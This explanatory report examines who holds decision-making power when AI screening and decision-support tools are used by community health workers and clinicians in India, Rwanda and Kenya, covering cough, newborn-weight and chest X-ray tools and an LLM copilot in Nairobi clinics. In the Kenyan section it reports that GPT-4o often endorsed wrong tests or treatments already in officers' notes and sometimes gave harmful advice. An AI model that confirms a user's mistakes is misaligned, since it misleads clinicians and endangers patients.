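# Who makes the final decision when AI tools are used in frontline health care in India, Africa and the Caribbean

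## Who treats patients at the frontline, and what does it mean to make the final decision?

A sick person in rural India, Rwanda or Nigeria often sees a community health worker or a diploma-holding clinician long before seeing a doctor. A community health worker (CHW) has limited clinical training, gives basic care in a community and refers patients to clinics. Developers and health ministries in India, Africa and the Caribbean now give frontline workers AI tools that look for signs of disease, sort patients by urgency or comment on a treatment plan, and they usually say that a person still makes the final decision. For example, Sagar Sen of Qure.ai, a Mumbai firm whose software reads medical scans, told the broadcaster CNA in *As AI reaches rural India* that AI should take on parts of the workload "while leaving clinical judgement with the healthcare worker". How much control the worker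 has in practice depends on what she knows and what she can do when she disagrees with the tool's output.

### The workers and the doctor above them

India has the largest workforce of this kind. Its CHWs are Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), each of whom typically serves about 1,000 people. *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026), from the news agency IANS, cites a government factsheet that put the number of ASHAs above 1.04 million in September 2026. *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025), a written answer to parliament from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, describes ASHAs as volunteers who receive a fixed monthly incentive and further payments for particular tasks. The ministry also gives them a drug kit and a mobile phone.

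ASHAs train in short courses. National trainers teach state trainers, who pass the material down through districts and blocks to the villages. The National Health Systems Resource Centre (NHSRC) is a technical body that supports the health ministry. Its *ASHA Module 7* (2021) sets out 20 to 24 days of residential training for the two modules on life-saving skills, which include newborn care. NHSRC's web page on the programme, *Community Process*, describes the ASHA as a facilitator, a service provider and an activist. It lists emergency, dental, eye and mental health care, and care of the elderly and the dying, as additions to her original tasks in maternal health, child health and infectious disease.

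*Malaria Training Module ASHA 2025* (2025), from NCVBDC, India's national centre for diseases that insects spread, shows how much an ASHA may do for a patient with fever. She pricks the patient's finger and runs a rapid test. If the strip shows *Plasmodium vivax*, she gives chloroquine for three days and primaquine for fourteen. If it shows *Plasmodium falciparum*, the more dangerous parasite, she gives a three-day artemisinin combination and a single dose of primaquine on the second day. If the test is negative, she gives no malaria drugs and refers the patient to the primary health centre if the fever persists. If the patient has danger signs such as convulsions, drowsiness, trouble breathing or being unable to drink, she refers them to a health facility at once. She relies on the strip for most of the diagnosis and on a chart for the dose, and uses her own judgment to decide whether the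 patient looks seriously ill.

Rwandan CHWs have a similar position but a somewhat wider clinical role. Rwanda's Ministry of Health counted 58,298 of them in *Minister Nsanzimana and Bill Gates visit Mwulire Sector to witness healthcare transformation* (2026). The ministry reported four in each cell, an administrative unit above the village. Four in each village fits the numbers better, because *Three decades of community health workers in primary healthcare delivery in Rwanda* (Hezagira, Gashema and colleagues, 2025) gave a 2018 figure of 58,567 CHWs in 14,873 villages. Villagers elect the CHWs, who treat malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea as cases arise and run scheduled services such as family planning and growth checks. According to the health organisation Jhpiego, they treat 60% of the country's uncomplicated malaria.

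Hezagira and colleagues interviewed 46 community health workers, 33 of whom had only primary schooling. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, so this share may not be representative, but it is consistent with the general picture of a workforce that learns on the job. The interviewees were proud that neighbours call them "doctor". They also asked for more training, and many had received no formal training for their current roles.

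Nigeria's community health extension workers (CHEWs) hold a three-year diploma, which is much more training than ASHAs receive, and are often the main providers in rural clinics. A CHEW may therefore receive the kind of patient an ASHA would refer. Kenya's clinical officers also hold a three-year diploma, but they diagnose and treat patients independently, with no doctor present. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinical officers oversaw the care of 9,691 patients who enrolled within twelve weeks.

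A doctor has a medical degree and a licence, and may diagnose and prescribe outside any fixed protocol, but doctors can be hard to reach. In Goa, on India's west coast, small government health centres have few specialist radiologists, and a doctor there told CNA that X-rays sent to larger hospitals used to take seven to ten days to be read. In Mwulire, in eastern Rwanda, many residents walked 16 kilometres for a basic consultation before a new health centre opened. A referral from a community health worker can take a family a day to follow, and if the worker decides not to refer, it may be some time before anyone makes another decision about the patient.

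### What the tools take in and what they give back

Some tools turn an image, a sound or a video into a score, a label or a measurement. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software such as Qure.ai's marks signs of disease on X-rays. In Goa, it flagged a small lung nodule on an X-ray that staff had taken because of a shoulder injury. Swaasa, an app that ASHAs in Andhra Pradesh have tried in a pilot, analyses a few seconds of coughing recorded on a smartphone and identifies people who should have a tuberculosis test. Shishu Maapan estimates a newborn's weight, height and head circumference from a video of about 30 seconds. Most of these tools are classifiers, which sort cases into categories, but Shishu Maapan gives measurements, and the ASHA compares the estimated weight with a standard for low weight. None of these tools proposes a treatment; each supplies one finding, and someone has to act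 on it.

Rule-based protocol apps take in answers to fixed questions and return the next step. Rwanda's CHWApp puts the national algorithm for common illnesses on a smartphone, using the same rules as the paper version. By December 2024 the government had given it to 1,500 community health workers. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* that such a closed decision tree may fit badly when a patient has unusual symptoms or a condition outside its scope. However, a supervisor can read every rule in advance and trace any piece of advice back to the answers that led to it.

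A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text. Clinical decision support is software that advises a health worker about a particular patient. An LLM used this way takes in a clinician's notes, a typed question or a transcript and returns written advice. In the Kenyan trial, the LLM worked alongside the electronic medical record. In the Rwandan study that Menon and colleagues designed, CHWs recorded their consultations, software transcribed and translated the recordings, and the LLM GPT-4 then produced a referral decision, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and a plan for managing the illness. That output covers nearly everything a clinician would decide, and it is harder to check than a protocol app's output because it doesn't come from a list of rules.

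LLM tools are still less common than other AI tools in poorer countries. In *AI for Health*, the research group Rethink Priorities reviewed 258 health organisations in late 2025 and judged 73 very likely to use the most advanced systems, including LLMs. It could confirm that only 25 of the 73 worked in low- and middle-income countries. The review was quick and relied on English-language sources, so it probably missed local developers.

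### Screening, triage and the threshold

Health programmes use these tools for screening and triage, which are easily confused. Screening means testing people who have not sought care, to find those who need a confirmatory test. An ASHA who goes from house to house with Swaasa is screening. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care or which test they should have next, as when a clinic with few laboratory tests uses X-ray scores to choose who gets one.

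A tool that produces a score needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a person as needing further tests or care. Its sensitivity at a given threshold is the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. A sick person whom the tool clears is a false negative, and a healthy person whom it flags is a false positive.

In an invented example, a programme screens 1,000 villagers, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The tool flags 9 of the 10 people with tuberculosis and 198 of the 990 without it, so 207 villagers need a confirmatory test, and fewer than one in twenty of them have the disease. If the programme lowers the threshold until sensitivity reaches 100% and specificity falls to 60%, the tool finds the tenth patient, but 406 villagers need the test.

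Whether finding one more patient is worth 199 more tests depends on money, laboratory capacity and how much harm a missed case does. Sen told CNA that his firm had learnt from earlier deployments that more findings create another bottleneck where the health system cannot deal with them. This judgement cannot be left to the software, or to the ASHA at the door, who sees only whether a patient is flagged. Whoever sets the threshold for a flag makes part of the decision about every patient before any worker meets them.

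### A child with a fever

An invented case shows what the final decision involves. A three-year-old girl has had a fever for two days. The village community health worker (CHW) tests her for malaria, and the result is negative. The CHW enters the symptoms into her phone, which advises care at home and no referral. But the girl is drowsy, and her mother mentions on the way out that she has not managed to drink anything since morning.

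Under the rules of this imaginary programme, the CHW may refer any child she is worried about, whatever the advice on her phone. This gives her formal authority, which is the right under law or programme rules to make the decision about a patient. Formal authority is different from effective control, which is the ability to judge a tool's output and change what happens to the patient.

To judge the advice, the CHW has to recognise that drowsiness and being unable to drink are danger signs, and trust that knowledge enough to go against the phone's advice. She can see the child, while the phone uses only what she typed and an LLM that reads a transcript uses only what people said aloud. But seeing the child helps her little if nobody has taught her what the signs mean.

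To change the outcome, the CHW has to get the girl to a clinic. The mother has to agree, the family needs a way to travel, and someone at the clinic has to be able to treat the child. If the clinic is 16 kilometres away and the family cannot go, the girl stays at home even though the CHW made the right decision.

A person can therefore have formal authority over a decision but almost no effective control over it. The reverse also happens, as when a software engineer with no right to decide about any patient sets a referral threshold that determines what happens to many of them.

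### When a human check makes patients safer

An override is a health worker's decision not to follow a tool's advice. The phone's advice about the girl may be right or wrong, and the CHW may follow or override it, so there are four possible cases. The table adds invented numbers for 1,000 children whom the phone advises against referring. The advice is wrong for 100 of them, and the CHWs override half of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice.

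| | CHW follows the advice | CHW overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right:** the child can safely stay at home | The child recovers at home (810 children) | The family makes a needless trip and the clinic loses time (90 children) |
| **Advice is wrong:** the child needs a clinic | A seriously ill child stays at home (50 children) | The child reaches care because the CHW stepped in (50 children) |

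If every CHW followed the phone's advice, 100 children would get the wrong decision. When CHWs can override the advice, 140 do, including 50 sick children who stay at home and 90 children who travel unnecessarily. The CHWs are five times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice, but errors still rise because much more of the advice is right. Override rates can therefore mislead unless they are reported with the numbers of patients.

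Let *w* be the share of the tool's advice that is wrong, *a* the share of wrong advice that workers override, and *b* the share of right advice that they override. If each override swaps one decision for its opposite, the share of patients who get the wrong decision is *w*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)*b*. This is lower than the tool's own error rate, *w*, only when *wa* is greater than (1 − *w*)*b*. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if they correct more decisions than they make wrong, which is harder with a better tool.

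Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but some are worse than others. In the table, 50 seriously ill children reached care and 90 trips were needless, a trade-off most people would accept. When the phone advises referral, an override keeps the child at home, so a mistaken override can leave a serious illness untreated, while a correct one only avoids a needless trip.

Suppose, though, that CHWs overrode one piece of advice in ten at random. They would send 10 sick children and 90 healthy ones to the clinic, and if a missed illness is bad enough, even that might count as an improvement. But the programme could get the same result by making the phone refer more children, so the workers' judgment would have added nothing. A human check adds safety of its own only if workers override wrong advice more often than right advice, because only that difference is evidence that they can tell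 the two apart. Workers may also rarely override the tool because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or the evidence points elsewhere. The right-hand column of the table is then almost empty, and patients get whatever the tool advises, including its errors.

That may still be better than what they had before. When Menon and colleagues planned their study, they assumed that Rwandan CHWs make the correct referral decision 73.3% of the time, a figure borrowed from an estimate for general practitioners. On the same benchmark, five LLMs, all now well behind the newest, scored between 79.7% and 92.0%. These scores come from questions CHWs had posed, not from real patient visits, so they are a rough guide at best. If they held in practice, a CHW who accepted every answer from the best of those models would serve her patients better than one who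 worked alone, but she would have no effective control over the decision. A tool can improve care even when the human check on it does nothing, so better care doesn't show that a person is deciding.

In the Rwandan study, panels of general practitioners use the same transcript to judge the community health worker's referral decision and the LLM's. Doing this across a planned 800 consultations should show how often each is right. The health workers never see the LLM's output, so the study cannot show which advice they would have overridden. To find that out, researchers have to give the advice to workers who are treating patients, as the Kenyan trial did.

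## Which decisions do AI screening tools in India leave to a person?

AI screening tools in India supply only a finding, so doctors and health workers still make real decisions about the patients a tool flags. But the tools clear most of the people they screen, and there is usually no later step where anyone would notice a mistake.

### From a cough to a tuberculosis test

Salcit Technologies, a start-up in Hyderabad, makes the Swaasa app. The government of Andhra Pradesh picked it as one of 18 winners from 297 entries in an innovation contest, and Salcit then tried it at two primary health centres in East Godavari district. *Prospective field deployment of Swaasa® AI for community-based screening of tuberculosis* (Nammi, Sripada and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot. Between 18 February and 7 April 2026, ASHAs and nurse-midwives went from house to house with Salcit's field staff and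 screened 7,879 adults, 42% of the people the programme had counted as vulnerable.

The programme decided whom to visit, and each adult decided whether to take part. The health worker asked set questions about symptoms and recorded the cough. The software combined the recording and the answers into a risk score, and thresholds fixed in advance determined whether the score was rated green, amber or red. People rated amber or red went for a nucleic acid amplification test, which detects the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. The diagnosis depended on the laboratory result, and CNA reported that some of those diagnosed then started treatment.

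In this sequence, the worker needs skill to get a usable recording and to persuade a person who may feel well to take a test. Neither task requires her to judge whether the person is ill. The programme tested all 780 people the app flagged, so the workers do not seem to have held any of them back. It is harder to tell whether they also referred people the app had cleared. Nammi and colleagues list 547 tests in March but only 394 flags, and the extra tests could be a backlog from February or people tested for other reasons.

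Of the 780 people tested, 11 had tuberculosis, or one in 71. Seven of them were among the 23 people with symptoms. Testing the other 757 people found 4 cases, or one in 189. An ASHA asking the usual questions would probably have sent the 23 people with symptoms for a test anyway, so the app's clearest benefit was finding the 4 patients without symptoms. This helped those patients and their families, but it took a lot of laboratory work.

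How many patients the app missed is unknown, because the programme did not systematically test the 7,099 people whom the app rated as low risk. Nammi and colleagues say the pilot therefore cannot show the tool's sensitivity or specificity. They instead cite earlier validation studies, which found 80% sensitivity and 65% specificity for tuberculosis. At 65% specificity, the app would have flagged about 2,750 people without tuberculosis in these villages, but it flagged only 769. The pilot's data cannot show why. Salcit or the programme may have used a stricter threshold than in the validation studies, which would normally mean missing more patients, or healthy villagers may cough differently from the people in those studies.

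The app also looked for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, and here equipment limited follow-up. The app rated 594 people as high risk, but only 160 of them had a breathing test, because the health centres tested people as their resources allowed. Results were abnormal for 151 of the 160. Nobody gave the same test to people whom the app had cleared, so there is no way to know how many of them would also have had abnormal results.

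Nearly all the evidence on Swaasa's accuracy comes from people with a stake in it. The pilot's lead author is the district tuberculosis officer who oversaw it, and her co-authors include Salcit staff. In *Development and clinical validation of Swaasa AI platform for screening and prioritization*, Yellapu, Rudraraju and colleagues (2023) built and tested the tuberculosis model on 567 people, 278 of whom had the disease. Screening a group in which half the people are ill is very different from screening a village where perhaps one person in several hundred is. A later study by Thangakunam, Chandy and colleagues, *Clinical Validation of Swaasa Artificial Intelligence Platform Using Cough Sounds*, had more outside involvement, through the Christian Medical College in Vellore, but ten of its fourteen authors worked for Salcit, including the chief executive.

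Outside testing is especially important for cough analysis because results vary widely with the recordings used. Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* lists studies of several tools. One of them, TBscreen, had a sensitivity of 16% to 80%, depending on the dataset.

The pilot's survey scores are also an incomplete measure of workers' opinions of Swaasa. The 32 health workers surveyed rated the app's ease of use at 83.8 out of 100 at one health centre and 92.6 at the other. All 20 respondents at one centre gave it top marks for usefulness. The respondents were nurse-midwives, community health officers and other mid-level staff, and none was an ASHA. Panthula Uha, who leads a team of ASHAs in the area, told CNA that the app could be difficult for some of them, depending on their age, education and familiarity with digital tools. The app had connection problems at first,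 and some people coughed directly at the workers, who had masks but worried about infection. Some workers also disliked holding their own phones near people who might have tuberculosis. Vasundhara Nammi, the district officer, said a larger rollout might need dedicated devices.

Salcit's chief executive, Venkat Yechuri, told CNA that the company had talked to every state government but had not secured a statewide or national contract and did not know what it would take to get one.

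### Weighing a newborn with a phone

Shishu Maapan, developed by the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, has gone further into routine government use. Magzter's *How AI Is Reshaping Child Health In India* describes Jyotsna Patel, an ASHA in the district of Daman, who now carries a phone, a wooden ruler and a cloth sheet on her rounds. She films the baby in an arc, and the phone shows the baby's weight. Patel told CNA that if the weight is low, she counsels the mother during the first visit, for example on exclusive breastfeeding.

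The ASHA has more say here than in the Swaasa pilot. The usual cut-off for low birth weight, 2.5 kg, is public and does not belong to any company. She also visits each baby several times in the first weeks, so she can see whether the baby is feeding and growing, and she may notice when one reading doesn't fit the others.

But the phone replaces the scale that the ASHA could have used to check the app's estimate. Patel said that she used to carry scales and tapes and now takes only the phone. Suppose a baby weighs 2.4 kg and the app estimates 2.6 kg. The ASHA would see a normal weight and, without a scale, could check it only by eye. Small errors matter most near the 2.5 kg cut-off for low birth weight, and about 18% of Indian babies weigh less than that at birth, according to a UNICEF report that CNA cites. The same report attributes 48% of newborn deaths to prematurity and low birth weight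 together.

The old method had faults too. Wadhwani AI's *Simplifying newborn anthropometry one smartphone video at a time* lists broken and uncalibrated scales, mistakes in copying numbers and the risk of data tampering. It promises "tamper-proof" measurements instead. That protects the records from invented numbers, but if an ASHA cannot correct a reading she believes is wrong, she also loses one of her few ways to disagree with the tool. A programme could protect the records and still let her disagree by storing the app's estimate and allowing her to add a reading from a scale.

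The size of the app's errors is hard to establish because there seems to be no published study by independent researchers that compares its measurements with those of a good scale. Wadhwani AI trained the model on data from more than 30,000 infants and calls its measurements accurate. Aparna Chaudhary, who leads Wadhwani AI's health work, told CNA that the local administration had already built the tool into its existing platform for ASHAs and now runs it. Wadhwani AI counts more than 635 trained ASHAs, a small share of India's total, in Arunachal Pradesh, Assam, and the territory of Dadra and Nagar Haveli and Daman and Diu.

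### Chest X-rays in Goa

In Goa, Qure.ai's software looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays that government hospitals and health centres take for any reason. The state has run the programme with Qure.ai and the drug company AstraZeneca since 2024. A person does not need to suspect cancer or know about the programme to have their X-ray checked.

When the software flags an X-ray, several people act on it. The doctors who use the software are trained to read X-rays, understand what a flag means and know where to send the patient. Specialists review the suspicious images and may order a CT scan for a much more detailed picture. A patient navigator tracks the alerts and guides each person through these steps, which can involve a journey of about 40 kilometres. Govind Desai, a chest physician in Goa, told CNA that this had cut a three-to-four-week process to three or four days.

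The navigator does not judge whether a nodule is dangerous, but her work strongly affects what happens to the patient, because a correct flag does not help someone who never reaches the scanner. The doctors have formal authority and a good chance of effective control, because they see the image and can order a better one, and the system helps the patient get to that scan. Of the three deployments, this one gives people the most power to correct the tool when it raises a false alarm.

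Qure.ai's software in Goa has flagged far more nodules than the number of cancers reported. Qure.ai's *DHS Goa Extends MoU with Qure.ai and AstraZeneca* (2025) reported that by April 2025 the software had screened over 33,800 X-rays and found 3,144 nodules, 143 of which it classed as high-risk. Doctors had confirmed one cancer. *Goa Crosses 1 Lakh Chest X-Rays Reviewed Using AI* (2026), also from Qure.ai, reported more than 100,000 X-rays, more than 10,500 nodules and 18 cancers by February 2026. A later report in the Telugu newspaper Sakshi, *ఏఐతో ముందుగానే లంగ్ కేన్సర్..! ఏకంగా 1.45 లక్షల మంది*, gave the health minister's figures of 146,135 people screened, 15,036 with lung abnormalities and 2,219 at high risk.

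The share of people with some abnormality has stayed near one in ten, but the share at high risk has risen from about 4 to about 15 in 1,000. The figures may not be fully comparable, because the earlier ones cover only nodules. But if the cut-off for high risk did move, that changed which patients the programme rushed to a specialist, before any specialist had seen them.

The software found nothing in the other 131,000 or so people. Radiologists in a conventional screening programme look at every scan, as Sakshi explains, while in Goa the software reads the scans first and marks the abnormal ones for doctors to review. A doctor may still look at an X-ray that the software has cleared, but a doctor who is treating a shoulder injury has little reason to search the lungs for a small nodule.

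Qure.ai has radiologists check some of the images its software clears. Ankit Modi, its chief strategy and growth officer, told Chowdhary in *‘AI is now driving early disease detection’* that radiologists review about 5% of the X-rays the software reads, within 24 hours. He was describing the company's work in general, so the share in Goa may differ. Reviewing one image in twenty is a sensible way to notice if the software is getting worse. But if the software misses a patient's cancer, there is about a 95% chance that this review won't include that patient's X-ray.

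The Goan figures count what the software found and don't measure its accuracy. They come from the companies and the government that run the programme. Qure.ai's *Government of Goa expands AI powered lung cancer screening* mentions that AstraZeneca has a pricing arrangement with the state for some of its medicines, which also gives the company an interest in the outcome. The 18 patients may well have benefited from an earlier diagnosis, but researchers would have to follow the people the software cleared to show how many cancers it missed.

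Even so, the programme is growing. The Goan's *Govt to make AI screening mandatory with chest X-rays in public hospitals* reports that the health minister wants the software to read every chest X-ray in Goa's public hospitals. Doctors would no longer choose whether to use it. According to Qure.ai's *AstraZeneca Signs MoU with Telangana Government*, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka have adopted a similar model, and Telangana has agreed to deploy one.

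### When software may replace the reader

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended in its *Consolidated guidelines on tuberculosis* (2021) that computer-aided detection (CAD) programs "may be used in place of human readers for interpreting digital chest X-rays". The recommendation covers screening and triage for people aged 15 and over, in populations where WHO already recommends screening. It is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence as low-certainty.

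The 2021 edition still appears to be the current one for screening. WHO's online collection of guidelines carried the recommendation unchanged in 2026, and WHO (2025) repeated it in the second edition of its module on tuberculosis and other illnesses. The list of suitable products has grown, however. Six products met the required standard after an independent assessment, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by the European AIDS Treatment Group. WHO still does not recommend CAD for children under 15.

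When a programme uses CAD this way, the software's score determines who gets a confirmatory test, and the laboratory and the clinician still decide who gets treated.

WHO's reasons were that many places have nobody trained to read X-rays and that trained readers often disagree. Its expert panel looked at three independent evaluations of three products, one of them an earlier version of Qure.ai's. With thresholds set to find about 90% of tuberculosis cases in screening, the software correctly cleared 23% to 66% of people without the disease. Human readers found 82% to 93% of cases and correctly cleared 14% to 63% of people without it. The ranges overlap so much that the panel saw little difference between software and people. The panel added that the readers in these studies may have been better than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics, which would make the comparison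 unfair to the software.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for cough analysis. The evaluators were independent, they used images that the developers had not trained on, and the panel did not know which product was which. The recommendation does not cover cough apps. In 2014, WHO set a minimum for tuberculosis screening tests of 90% sensitivity (cases found) and 70% specificity (healthy people cleared). Swaasa misses both, with 80% sensitivity and 65% specificity by its developer's own figures. These results are not far from what WHO reports for asking people about cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss, which has 71% sensitivity and 64% specificity. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different populations, but it leaves unclear how much the recording adds to the questions.

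One drawback the panel identified was that it had no data on how well the software detects lung diseases other than tuberculosis, which a human reader might notice on the same image. Another was that the same product at the same threshold performed very differently from one place to another. WHO therefore calls it essential to calibrate the threshold for each setting, and a 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, helps programmes do so. If a programme keeps the manufacturer's threshold, the resulting balance between missed patients and unnecessary tests may be one that suits a different country.

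### The people whom nobody reviews

Suppose that a programme X-rays 10,000 people, of whom 50 have tuberculosis. It can choose between two thresholds, with these invented results:

| | Lower threshold (90% sensitivity, 70% specificity) | Higher threshold (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis whom the tool flags | 45 | 40 |
| People with tuberculosis whom it clears | 5 | 10 |
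| Healthy people whom it sends for tests | 2,985 | 995 |
| Everyone whom it clears | 6,970 | 8,965 |

Whoever sets the threshold also chooses how many patients the screening will miss. The lower threshold finds five more patients but requires 1,990 more tests on healthy people. A programme whose laboratory can run only 1,500 tests has to choose the higher threshold or leave people waiting.

Clinicians cannot undo this choice later if they see only the people whom the tool flags, because they can clear false alarms but cannot find the patients it missed. If they review the group flagged at the lower threshold, recognise 95% of the people with tuberculosis and clear 80% of the healthy ones, the number of healthy people sent for further tests falls from 2,985 to 597. The number of patients found also falls, from 45 to about 43, because the clinicians miss some too. In general, if the tool has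 sensitivity *s* and the reviewers have sensitivity *r* among flagged patients, the whole process finds a share *s* × *r* of the people who are ill. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, this share cannot exceed *s*, however good the clinicians are.

The obvious remedy is for a person to look at every X-ray, but programmes usually buy the software because they have nobody to do that. Most of the villagers whom Swaasa cleared would not otherwise have had a tuberculosis test that spring, so a missed case arguably leaves them little worse off. That argument is weaker if someone who later develops a cough stays at home because of a green result, and weaker still for people who came to a clinic because they felt ill and whose X-ray a doctor might otherwise have read. WHO similarly says that missing a disease has different ethical consequences for people who sought care and people who did not.

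A cheaper safeguard is to let the health worker refer anyone who worries her, whatever the tool's result. She can see weight loss or hear that a relative has tuberculosis, so this rule would give her some control over what happens to patients the tool clears. It works only for patients who look or sound ill. If the app had missed the 4 people in Andhra Pradesh who had tuberculosis without symptoms, the rule would not have helped them.

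Programmes can also test a sample of the people the tool clears, but the sample has to be large when a disease is rare. In the example, testing a random 5% of the cleared group at the lower threshold would mean about 350 more tests, with a 77% chance of finding no missed cases. At the higher threshold, where the tool misses twice as many patients, that chance would still be about 60%, so the programme could conclude very little from finding none. Spot checks suit Goa's X-rays better, because a radiologist compares readings of the same image and lung abnormalities appear in about one image in ten. For tuberculosis, the dependable way to count missed patients is a study in which everyone has the confirmatory test, including the people the tool cleared. In the Swaasa pilot, that would have meant up to 7,099 more laboratory tests, about nine times as many as the programme ran on the people the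 app had flagged.

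## What did clinicians in Kenya do with AI advice they were free to ignore?

AI Consult, an LLM tool at a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gives advice after a clinical officer has examined the patient and written down a diagnosis and a plan. Screening software in India, by contrast, gives its result before any clinician has formed a view of the patient. Officers using AI Consult can act on its advice or ignore it, and they ignored much of it. When physicians reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings, they found that officers had rejected sound advice far more often than they had accepted unsafe advice.

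Penda Health, the organisation behind AI Consult, is a private social enterprise whose 16 clinics are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Its officers keep their notes in an electronic medical record, and AI Consult can comment only on what they have typed there.

### When officers had to ask for advice

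Penda released the first version in February 2024. An officer who wanted a second opinion clicked a button in the record and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a management plan. The software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displayed the reply.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the button for requesting AI advice rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. The study also drew on interviews and discussions with 42 staff. Officers often did not ask for advice when a case looked familiar. That saves time with a common cold, but an officer who is confident in a wrong diagnosis also has no reason to ask. Some staff trusted the tool less after it recommended drugs they could not get in Kenya or mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.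 Sometimes the network failed and no advice arrived.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which officers had asked the AI for its most detailed feedback. In 62% of those visits, the officer changed nothing in response. The physicians judged that 115 of the AI's replies (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice, and in 67 of those cases (58%) some or all of that advice appeared in the final record. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

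On those figures, officers were more than twice as likely to follow harmful advice as helpful advice. Part of the gap may be because officers could often follow harmful advice without changing their plan, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing it. The researchers reviewed the 37 replies that raised major safety concerns and found that most of the problems were omissions, as when GPT-4o endorsed a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. The 58% therefore probably includes many officers who kept to their own mistake. Endorsing such mistakes is still a weakness in the tool, because an officer who asks for a second opinion and gets agreement is less likely to reconsider.

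One officer followed a harmful AI recommendation and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately. Another rejected an unsafe recommendation and correctly referred the patient. GPT-4o also misread local shorthand. In one record, it interpreted "FGC", which stood for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision.

The officers rated about a third of the replies, and Obong’o and colleagues found that 99.5% of those ratings were positive. In the other study, physicians found potential harm in one reply in thirteen. The two studies covered different sets of visits, but the contrast suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to safety.

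### Advice that appears unasked

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a second version that runs in the background of every visit. Each time an officer finishes one part of the patient's record (main complaint, examination notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, along with Penda's instructions, which summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

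A green tick means the model found no problems. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert marks a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then leave the plan as it is or change it, in which case the software checks it again.

Officers often took one part of AI Consult's advice and left another. In one example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), an officer had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis left out the anaemia and suggested iron tests, among other things. The officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis, but the final record lists no iron tests.

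The timing of an alert affects how easily an officer can use it. Penda first tried running the check only when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also made missing vital signs trigger a red alert, but relaxed the rule on gaps in the patient's history because those alerts appeared too often. As with the thresholds for X-ray software, people who never meet the patient decide which cases a clinician has to look at again.

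### How Penda got officers to respond

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, studied 39,849 visits.

At first, officers who could see the alerts did hardly better than officers who could not. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda checked a number of alerts, judged them generally sound and began a campaign to get officers to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached the others. Penda also told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among officers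 with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

The campaign makes it harder to say how free the officers were. They could still overrule the software, but their employer counted every unresolved red alert, even those an officer had good reason to reject. One clinician complained in a survey that the tool marked injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An officer in that position could give the right treatment and get a worse score for it, although Korom and colleagues describe the rankings as encouragement and mention no penalties.

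OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to review the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as an error. After the campaign began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. In the first month, before the campaign, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that chance could explain.

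These gains are large, but they depend on what clinicians wrote in their notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, which can make the same care look better. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance. OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Among patients who answered a call eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. About six in ten patients did not answer.

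The colours helped identify treatment errors, but a green tick did not rule them out. The physicians found such errors in 68% of visits where the last check of the treatment was red and in 34% where it was green. A green tick gave the officer no prompt to look for an error, much as a doctor in Goa has little reason to search an X-ray that the software has cleared.

Staff reported two deaths during the study as safety events. A young adult with chest pain died in the group whose alerts were hidden from clinicians, after the software had flagged the need for closer checks of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the AI group, after several red alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the study, when red alerts did not display reliably, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

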